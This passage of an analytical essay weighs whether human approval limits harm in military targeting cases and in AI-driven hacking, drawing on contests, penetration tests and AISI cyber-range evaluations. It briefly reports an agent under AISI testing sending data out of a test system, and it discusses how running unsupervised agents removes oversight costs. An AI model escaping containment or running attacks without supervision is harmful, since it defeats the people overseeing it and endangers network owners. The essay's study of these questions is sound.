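This leaves out some of the weapons for which limits would matter most. A drone runs out of fuel and missiles, which limits the damage from even a badly planned launch, but a worm can keep copying itself to new computers. A rule against weapons with unpredictable effects, like the one the Red Cross wants, would have been a good reason not to release the Morris worm or NotPetya.

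Other law applies to hacking in wartime. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, take precautions to spare civilians, and refuse an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts as binding the basic duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid excessive harm.

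These duties belong to people, and a commander can't pass them on to software. But they don't set how often a person must approve what the software does. A commander who checks the target carefully and restricts an agent to one military network could probably let it take hundreds of steps overnight without breaking the law. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to meet if no one is monitoring the agent, which is an argument for keeping someone on the loop.

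Most government hacking happens outside war, and much of it is spying, which the Red Cross's definition of an attack excludes. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force also applies in peacetime, but few hacking operations do enough damage to count as force. No treaty requires a government to have a person approve the steps of a peacetime hacking operation.

National rules on authorisation are more specific. In 2012 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order that leaked the next year. It required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. Trump replaced it in 2018 with another classified order, which let the Pentagon approve more operations itself. US law also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, but this notice comes after the operation, so it can't stop it.

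Britain has stricter approval rules for much of its domestic hacking. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency that wants to hack a device generally needs a warrant approved by both a minister and a senior judge. The judge's role is a working example of giving the decision to someone with no stake in the operation's success. An ordinary warrant lasts six months, and the minister and judge don't approve each command during that time. They would see little difference between a person typing the commands and an AI agent choosing them.

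Both systems put the human decision at the start of an operation. This can prevent a bad operation, and a warrant that names its targets also limits how far a good one should go. But the published rules don't settle whether someone must watch an agent while it works, whether it must stop when nobody answers, or what it should do when it reaches a computer that nobody foresaw when the warrant was issued. Secret rules may cover some of this. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon's own organisations, so it would not directly bind private companies even without its cyber exemption. A separate US memorandum in August 2026 dealt with private companies' cyber operations.

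## Has human approval limited harm in war?

Soldiers could refuse a machine's proposed target long before the current debate about AI. When they approved one with disastrous results, investigators were sometimes able to establish what their screens had shown and how many seconds they had to decide.

### Patriot batteries that shot down friendly planes

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries hit two friendly planes, killing two British airmen in a Tornado and the American pilot of an F/A-18. The software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

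Hawley (2007), an Army researcher, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew who fired at the Tornado had less than ten seconds to respond to what appeared to be a missile heading for their radar. The plane's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably lost power without the airmen noticing. FlightGlobal (2004), summarising the British inquiry, adds that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of a problem with its communications equipment. This seems to mean that the battery was operating separately from other units, not that it fired without its crew.

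US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, closer adherence to those rules would not have prevented the shootdown.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot missile system's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew that reacts slowly might die. But in Iraq the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

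If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. The true error rate isn't public, but an operator who knew that friendly flights far outnumbered missiles would have had good reason to hesitate.

Patriot operators didn't know how fallible the software was. Hawley found that the system had misclassified objects in tests before the war, but that this information never reached operator training. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and considered the Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Operators who had never been told that the software could mistake a jet for a missile were unlikely to spend their ten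 seconds checking for that mistake.

After the F/A-18 was lost, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to the newsletter Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger team at battalion headquarters, and began revising its training.

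These changes gave operators more control but didn't work immediately. When Hawley observed a test of the new software around 2006, friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". The test unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data from the ship's computer. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military planes also used. The crew picked up a military transponder signal, probably from a plane on the ground, and wrongly concluded that an F-14 fighter was approaching.

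The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft but didn't identify their type. It showed the plane climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew told their captain, William Rogers, that the plane was descending towards them and speeding up.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the plane and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the plane for roughly the last four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. He was also directing the battle with the gunboats, and one of his guns had jammed.

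Rogers at first refused to fire when the plane was 20 miles away, although he had permission and his air-defence adviser wanted him to. He waited because the ship had detected none of the radar signals he would expect from a fighter. He fired when the plane was about nine miles away, after hearing that it was diving. All 290 people aboard died, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

The adviser could have corrected the mistake by looking at the console in front of him, which showed the plane climbing. He trusted his colleagues' reports instead, and Rogers trusted him. Several people were involved between the radar reading and the missile launch, but each relied on what the previous one had said rather than checking independently.

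Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that doesn't fit the story they expect. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), offers a simpler explanation. Rogers asked about the plane by its computer-generated track number, but the computer had reassigned that number to a US Navy jet far away. He was told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also examines the track-number explanation.

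If the track numbers caused the confusion, the design of Aegis contributed to the mistake, because it made it easy to ask about the wrong plane. In that case, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was too generous in saying only that Aegis "performed as designed". Crowe himself wanted the ship's main screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it decided the outcome, because the plane was still approaching and hadn't answered the ship's warnings. Local guidance also told ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so Rogers needed proof that the plane was harmless and had less than a minute to find it. Crist later had that instruction corrected.

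The commander of a nearby frigate, David Carlson, had less advanced equipment but correctly concluded that the plane was an airliner. His radar showed it climbing, and he detected no signals typical of an F-14. When he pointed his missile radar at the plane to provoke a reaction, it didn't respond. But he assumed that the Vincennes had better information than he did and didn't pass on his view.

The Vincennes incident weakens the case for the Defense Science Board's recommendation to give Patriot operators more control. The ship's crew already had that control, and they overlooked correct data that would have counted against firing. More control helps only if operators can check the most important facts quickly, and on the Vincennes those facts were on a small console that the decision-maker wasn't reading.

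### Twenty seconds for each person

In Gaza after October 2023, Israeli software reportedly selected people as targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers described one such system, Lavender, to +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, whose investigation is reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

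At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as possible targets, though the number changed whenever the army moved the threshold. One officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked mainly that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officers didn't have to look at the intelligence behind a score.

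At that speed, reviewing everyone on the list would take

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

One person working eight-hour days could finish the reviews in 26 days, and ten people could finish them in less than three. Reviews this short hardly limit the number of strikes. If each review took two hours instead, the same ten people would need about two and a half years without a day off.

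A commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, complained in a 2021 book that people were a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and he wanted machines to produce targets faster. But slow approval probably kept the number of strikes down in earlier wars, when officers built a detailed case against each of a few dozen senior commanders.

The army began relying on Lavender after intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking the target's sex would catch some of these mistakes. But B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check would miss all of those.

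These numbers count people marked, not people killed. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah. The supply of bombs seems to have limited the strikes more than the reviews did.

The harm also depended on how many civilians officers were allowed to kill in one strike. In the first weeks, the sources said, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. When it lowered the number to five, B. said it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home. The lower number limited the harm each approval could cause, and it prevented strikes that a 20-second review would have let through. But it relied on software that miscounted the people in each house, and the army later raised the number again.

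Stopping a strike could save the family in the targeted house, but it didn't necessarily reduce the total number of strikes. Another officer, C., said that if an attack didn't go ahead, "you immediately move on to the next target", and that another 36,000 were waiting.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejects much of this account. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

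Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts are partly compatible. The military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be true if reviewers were supposed to investigate and didn't. The military's denial that the system produces a list of approved targets is harder to reconcile with the officers' statements that they treated its output almost as an order. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the military's systems.

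The Cove, an Australian Army publication, argues that the army needed a clear review procedure whichever figures are right. The calculation supports this to some extent, because even if reviews took 200 seconds instead of 20, ten people could still get through the whole list in 26 days. The conclusion would change only if the military is right that analysts investigated every target properly, which would take far longer than 200 seconds each.

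Human decisions also contributed to the harm. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* emphasises that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. People chose the threshold, the permitted number of civilian deaths and the policy of bombing homes. Several officers described a mood of revenge after Hamas's attack, and B. said he trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Giving a reviewer in that state of mind two hours instead of 20 seconds might not make them any less likely to approve a strike.

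### The school in Minab

*AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that the United States made 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, or about one every three minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that a human always made the final decision on "what to strike, what not to strike, and when to strike".

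On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

Early reports mostly blamed people. Officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a preliminary finding that the New York Times reported and Futurism relayed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the military missed the note. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes AI as unlikely to be the main cause.

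Later reporting gave AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review also told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The headline overstates this, since AI was one of several causes. Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight than the early ones because its sources were involved in the review.

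By late October, the Pentagon still had not published the findings of its probe into the strike on a school in Iran, which lawmakers had demanded by July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Senate Armed Services Committee also voted to limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released them, according to Amnesty International USA.

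None of these accounts suggests that a machine launched the missiles by itself. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, said the strike did not cross his company's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude". Human approval may matter for deciding who is responsible, but the rule Amodei relied on allowed the strike.

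The reviewers of the Minab strike had a different problem from the crew of the Vincennes. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Reading the same file more carefully would not have helped. However, newer satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school there. It is unclear whether anybody asked for a comparison of old and new images.

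Such a comparison would have been feasible. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If comparing the images took ten minutes per target, the whole list would take 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. The ten minutes is a guess, but even at an hour per target, about 125 analysts could finish in a day. The reviewers could have waited for the answer because a school is stationary, unlike an aircraft approaching at five miles a minute.

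### When people refused

The best-known refusal happened in a Soviet bunker on 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

Petrov later explained that five missiles seemed far too few for the start of a nuclear war. He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The alarm was false, apparently caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

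Petrov, whom people often credit with preventing a nuclear war, couldn't launch the Soviet missiles himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and order a response, and they might have refused too. Even so, his case is strong evidence that a person can stop a disaster that a machine's output makes more likely. The possible harm from one wrong approval was so large that a single good refusal could justify many thousands of hours of otherwise useless review.

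Petrov and Rogers each had only minutes, during a tense period, to respond to a warning that turned out to be false. Rogers even used similar reasoning when he held fire at 20 miles because evidence he expected was missing. But Petrov could treat the lack of confirmation as a reason to report a false alarm, whereas Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he kept waiting for it. A human in the loop is more likely to prevent harm when doubt leads to inaction and the person has evidence from outside the machine.

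Routine decisions not to fire get much less attention. The day before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American cruiser, the USS Halsey, warned two Iranian aircraft by radio near the Strait of Hormuz. The aircraft turned away, according to Cox, who covers the encounter in one sentence of his history.

### Why the record contains so few refusals

A wrongly approved attack may leave wreckage, bodies and angry governments, so officials investigate it. When someone correctly refuses to fire on an airliner, the plane lands as usual and nobody investigates the decision.

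Investigating the mistaken attacks that went ahead can show how reviewers fail, but not how often. Suppose that machines recommend 100 mistaken attacks. Investigators would have five to study if reviewers refused 95, and 95 to study if reviewers refused only five, but in both cases a person would have approved every attack they studied. Similarly, nobody can work out from two shootdowns what share of false alarms Patriot crews caught, because the public record doesn't show how many they ignored.

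Secrecy makes this worse. Petrov's story became public only in the 1990s. His superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log properly during the alarm, so the official record of that night was incomplete. Rogers, by contrast, later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but an officer who compared them would see little reward for refusing.

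The refusals missing from the record probably make human review look worse than it is, but some wrong approvals are missing too. If a strike in Gaza killed a man who was carrying a militant's old phone, the army might have counted him as a militant and had no reason to investigate. Some apparent refusals may also have been undiscovered mistakes, such as a decision to ignore a real threat that then went away.

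Besides keeping the targeting records that the Senate's draft defence bill would require, armies could list the targets their operators refused and check afterwards what was really there. If they also checked the approved targets, they could estimate what share of mistaken targets operators catch in real operations.

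## How much does a human still add to automated hacking?

In the military cases, the person mainly decided whether to fire. Someone who runs a hacking agent may also contribute skill, such as recognising which of a hundred leads is worth following. If attacks fail without that skill, a shortage of skilled people limits the number of attacks, even where no rule requires a human in the loop.

Suppose an attack takes 40 hours of an expert's work. Ten experts working 40-hour weeks can carry out at most ten attacks a week, and training another expert takes years. If each attack needs only a two-minute approval, ten people working the same hours can approve 12,000 a week, and they don't have to be experts. An attacker is unlikely to run out of people who can click "approve", so a human step that needs no skill does little more than delay the attack.

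Hacking contests and laboratory tests give some idea of how much human skill an attack still needs. Most measure what software does alone, and a few compare the same software with and without human help.

### Machines against machines in 2016

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first hacking tournament between machines in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams had entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final. Each team's system had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, use them to attack its opponents, and repair its own copy before opponents could exploit it, according to DARPA (2016). The systems scored points for attack and defence, and lost points if their own software stopped working properly.

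The machines played 96 rounds without human help. They were air-gapped, meaning they had no network connection to the outside world. Communications of the ACM reported that the only data link was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs, and that the people who had spent two years preparing the machines watched from a lounge next to the stage.

The winner was Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, which earned $2 million. Mayhem crashed more than halfway through but still scored 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036 (Zurier, 2016, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*). Its builders might have been able to fix the problem, but the rules didn't let them intervene. Mayhem had led for most of the tournament, and its lead was large enough to make up for the lost points.

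Seven machines attacked one another for hours with no human in the loop. This was safe because the attacks couldn't leave the stage, so nobody had to judge whether any particular attack was too dangerous. Testers have since taken more risks with AI agents. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems while testing an agent that had access to the open internet.

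Mayhem went straight from the tournament to DEF CON's capture-the-flag contest, where it faced 14 of the world's best human teams. Teams in these contests win points for breaking into deliberately flawed software, usually by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Mike Walker, who ran DARPA's challenge, said beforehand that anything better than last place "would be shocking". Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, according to the organisers, LegitBS (2016). The winners had 113,555, but the team just above Mayhem was 1,321 points ahead of it.

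Brumley led ForAllSecure and also mentored the human team that won, so he knew both sides. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018), he reports that Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. At one point the winning team suspected a weakness in a line of code but couldn't work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem could. Brumley thought people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of attack, while machines were more precise and could examine far more software.

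### Finding and repairing flaws for $152 a task

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested defence. In the 2025 final, seven systems tried to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The organisers had planted most of these flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the systems ran for about 143 hours on isolated networks with no human intervention.

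In the final, the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% of the planted flaws.

The contest awarded three to six points for a working repair and one or two for proof that a flaw existed. That proof only had to make the program misbehave, for instance by crashing, and an attacker must do much more to get into a company's network and steal its files. The contest therefore doesn't show that these systems could carry out an attack. But attackers also have to find flaws, and that part of their work became much cheaper.

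People had also done a lot of work before the 143 hours began. DARPA held three unscored practice rounds, and Zhang and colleagues say the fixes made after them prevented failures in the final. An attacker could likewise use experts to build and debug a system, then run it many times without them. The supply of experts would then limit how many systems attackers can build, but not how many attacks they can launch with each one.

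After the final, DARPA paid the teams to try their systems on important software outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found another 83 flaws by March 2026. People were involved again at this stage, since DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they dealt with the software's maintainers.

### People with AI against people without it

In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges and separate categories for human teams and teams with AI agents. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with agents. People supervised the agents, so the contest compared people working without AI to people working with it.

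Teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was only 1.69. The overall figure probably overstates how much agents help, because people who make the effort to set one up are likely to be more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about a quarter of the teams with agents.

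According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with an AI agent solved 32. But the best teams with agents worked three to four times faster. That speed might matter more than solving four more challenges to an attacker who can choose among thousands of possible victims, while a spy who needs to get into one well-protected ministry would probably prefer the human team.

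Many of the strongest teams now use both people and AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent. Accounts registered to agents earned only 4.6% of all points, but that figure would leave out points from any answers that people got from an AI model and submitted from their own accounts.

Giving AI to people with little skill helped them less than one might expect. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. In the trial, 157 people, half of them using AI models from 2025, attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether they finished. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points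 for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Part of the problem may have been that these people had to direct the AI themselves. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,299 chat messages between an AI assistant and 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest. It concluded that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Some inexperienced participants kept asking for another answer, hoping one would work. This succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests overall.

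CSAW, a student-run contest, produced a similar result in 2025. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of working on the same 16 challenges. The 17 teams that talked to an AI model and ran the tools themselves averaged 2.7 solved challenges. Two teams whose agents worked alone averaged 5.5, and three teams that combined an agent with human help averaged 7.7. The paper calls the 17 teams' approach "human-in-the-loop", but those people did far more than approve actions.

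Five teams are too few to show that agents caused the higher scores, especially since the teams chose their own methods and the better engineers may have chosen to build agents. Human help wasn't useful on every type of challenge. When the task was to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, the combined teams solved 44% of the challenges and the agents alone solved none. On website challenges, however, the agents alone solved 50% and the combined teams 33%.

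### One agent with and without a person

Tang and colleagues also made the most direct comparison. They gave the 17 challenges from the university contest to a commercial security agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody had published the challenges, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Working alone, the agent solved 12 of them and scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points. That score would have put it second among the human teams, and the AI use cost about $95.

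The agent's developers then gave it occasional help on the five challenges it had failed. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and would have put it first.

Tang and colleagues describe one of these rescues. The agent had used up its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a screen on a test machine without one. An experienced person told it to study the program without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. The agent did everything else. The person's experience mattered, but some of their help made up for the limits of the agent's machine, so the agent might have needed less help on a better-equipped one.

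The person's help added 800 points. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, so the two extra solutions must have been one easy challenge and one medium. The person and the agent together still failed a hard challenge and two medium ones.

Changing the model added almost five times as many points as the person did. The same agent scored 1,100 points with Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and weaker model, and 3,800 more with Sonnet 4.5. This comparison may overstate the person's contribution, because the agent got another try at each failed challenge, and one of those tries might have worked without help. On the other hand, the developers stepped in only after the agent had failed. Someone who guided it from the start might also have saved time and money on the other 12 challenges.

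AI models often got stuck in 2025. When Anthropic entered Claude in a contest for technology companies that June, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place out of about 180 teams. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. A person who could help it when it got stuck would have been most useful after the first hour.

### AI agents and professionals on a real network

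Contest challenges are deliberately built with a solution, whereas a real network has thousands of computers, most of which have no useful weakness. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested people and AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses and gave several AI agents the same job. The agents included two versions of ARTEMIS, a system the researchers had built. They compared ten hours of work and scored each valid finding by how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

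| Participant | Findings reported | Share that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The one who beat it had studied the public part of the network before the test, so that person's lead might have been smaller if both had prepared equally.

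The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 for a professional tester. Lin and colleagues emphasise a cheaper version, which used GPT-5 and cost $18 an hour, but it beat only half of the professionals and reported almost as many false findings as real ones. AI prices have fallen since then, so agents will compare better on cost now.

The $18 hourly cost also excludes the people who supervised the agents. A researcher watched them constantly and could end the session, and a university IT employee monitored the network. ARTEMIS therefore had a human on the loop, although nobody needed to stop it. If the researcher's time had cost $30 an hour, the cheaper version would have cost $48 an hour, which would remove most of its advantage. A criminal who doesn't care whether a hospital's server crashes can avoid this expense by running the agents unsupervised.

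No one was really defending the network, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The ten hours were also short compared with a professional test, which usually lasts a week or two.

In the test, the professionals checked their results better than ARTEMIS did. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed. The best professionals also followed up a discovery to see where else it led, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness that required using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS was bad at. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because the professionals gave up when their browsers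 refused to open its page.

Lin and colleagues then tested how much hints would help. They chose four weaknesses that people had found but the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it clues ranging from detailed descriptions to little more than which computer to look at. It found each weakness at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS was held back by not recognising promising weaknesses, and that it could usually carry out the attack once it did. They made only one attempt at each level of hint, but the conclusion fits Brumley's observation in 2016 that people were still better at knowing where to look.

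Giving a hint takes much less time than carrying out an attack. If an agent needs only a hint from an expert, one expert can help many agents at once.

### Complete attacks with nobody helping

By 2026 some models could complete a whole simulated attack without hints. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built by experts. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, while the other, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

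AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that an updated version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the cyber range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. The Decoder reported that later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, got through nearly all of that range.

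These networks were small, and the agents started with access that an attacker would first have to obtain. AISI notes that the ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. The scores therefore show that a model can connect many steps into one attack, but not that it can do so while defenders are trying to remove it from the network.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

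These estimates help show whether the person's contribution has shrunk. Under AISI's limit on computing, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that gained 800 points from human help in the university contest, could succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview would very likely have needed less help with the same 17 challenges, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a newer model, so the size of the change is a guess.

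AI models still fail many of the harder hacking tests, which leaves plenty for a person to do. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes an evaluation it carried out with OpenAI in September 2026, using challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in one generation, but it left 140 challenges unsolved, some of which an expert working with the model might have solved. As models improve, the expert's contribution may keep shifting to harder problems, and ordinary, poorly defended networks would be the first places where attackers no longer need an expert.

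### More attempts instead of an expert

Attackers can replace some human help by spending more on computing or by running the agent again. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of the computing an agent used during a test improved its performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

Suppose an agent completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time, as Mythos Preview did, and each step is equally difficult. Its chance of getting through any one step is then

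0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

Now suppose an expert is on call and rescues the agent half of the times it gets stuck. The chance of failing at each step falls from 1.6% to 0.8%, and the chance of completing the attack rises from 60% to about 78%. But if the attacker runs the agent twice without any help, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.4² = 84%

A second attempt would therefore help more than the expert, and it may also be cheaper. The Decoder puts the cost of one long AISI test run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those models are weaker than Mythos Preview, so they would need more attempts or might never succeed. But open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only about seven months on this range.

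The expert becomes more valuable as the attack gets longer. With the same chance of failure at each step, the agent would complete a 100-step attack 20% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the expert on call. Without the expert, the attacker would need three attempts to beat that 45%, because the chance that at least one succeeds is about 36% with two attempts and 49% with three.

This calculation assumes that failures are unrelated and that the target doesn't react. If the agent always gets stuck at the same place, as with the program that needed a screen, a tenth attempt will fail like the first. On a defended network, a failed attempt may also alert somebody, who then closes the way in. An expert therefore helps most when an attacker has one important target and only one chance, and less when a criminal will accept any victim and can let most attempts fail.

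The need for an expert's help may no longer limit the number of attacks very much. In the 32-step example, the agent would call on the expert about 0.45 times per attack. If each call took half an hour (an invented figure), the expert would spend an average of 13 or 14 minutes on each attack and could support about 35 in an eight-hour day. An expert who had to carry out every step personally could hardly manage that many.

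### Skill that makes the attack worse

In all of these tests, people also chose the target and sometimes obtained the first access to it. A real attacker must do both, and must also decide which files are worth stealing, get paid and avoid arrest. Some of this takes skill that hacking tests don't measure. Choosing a target may take only a one-sentence instruction, but an agent couldn't know which company's plans a spy agency wants unless somebody told it.

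Tang and colleagues recommend keeping a human in the loop because it makes agents better at solving hacking challenges. That is good advice for an authorised tester, whose client wants to know about as many weaknesses as possible, but it would be equally good advice for an attacker. In the university contest, the person who got the agent unstuck turned two failures into successes, which would have been two more break-ins in a real attack.

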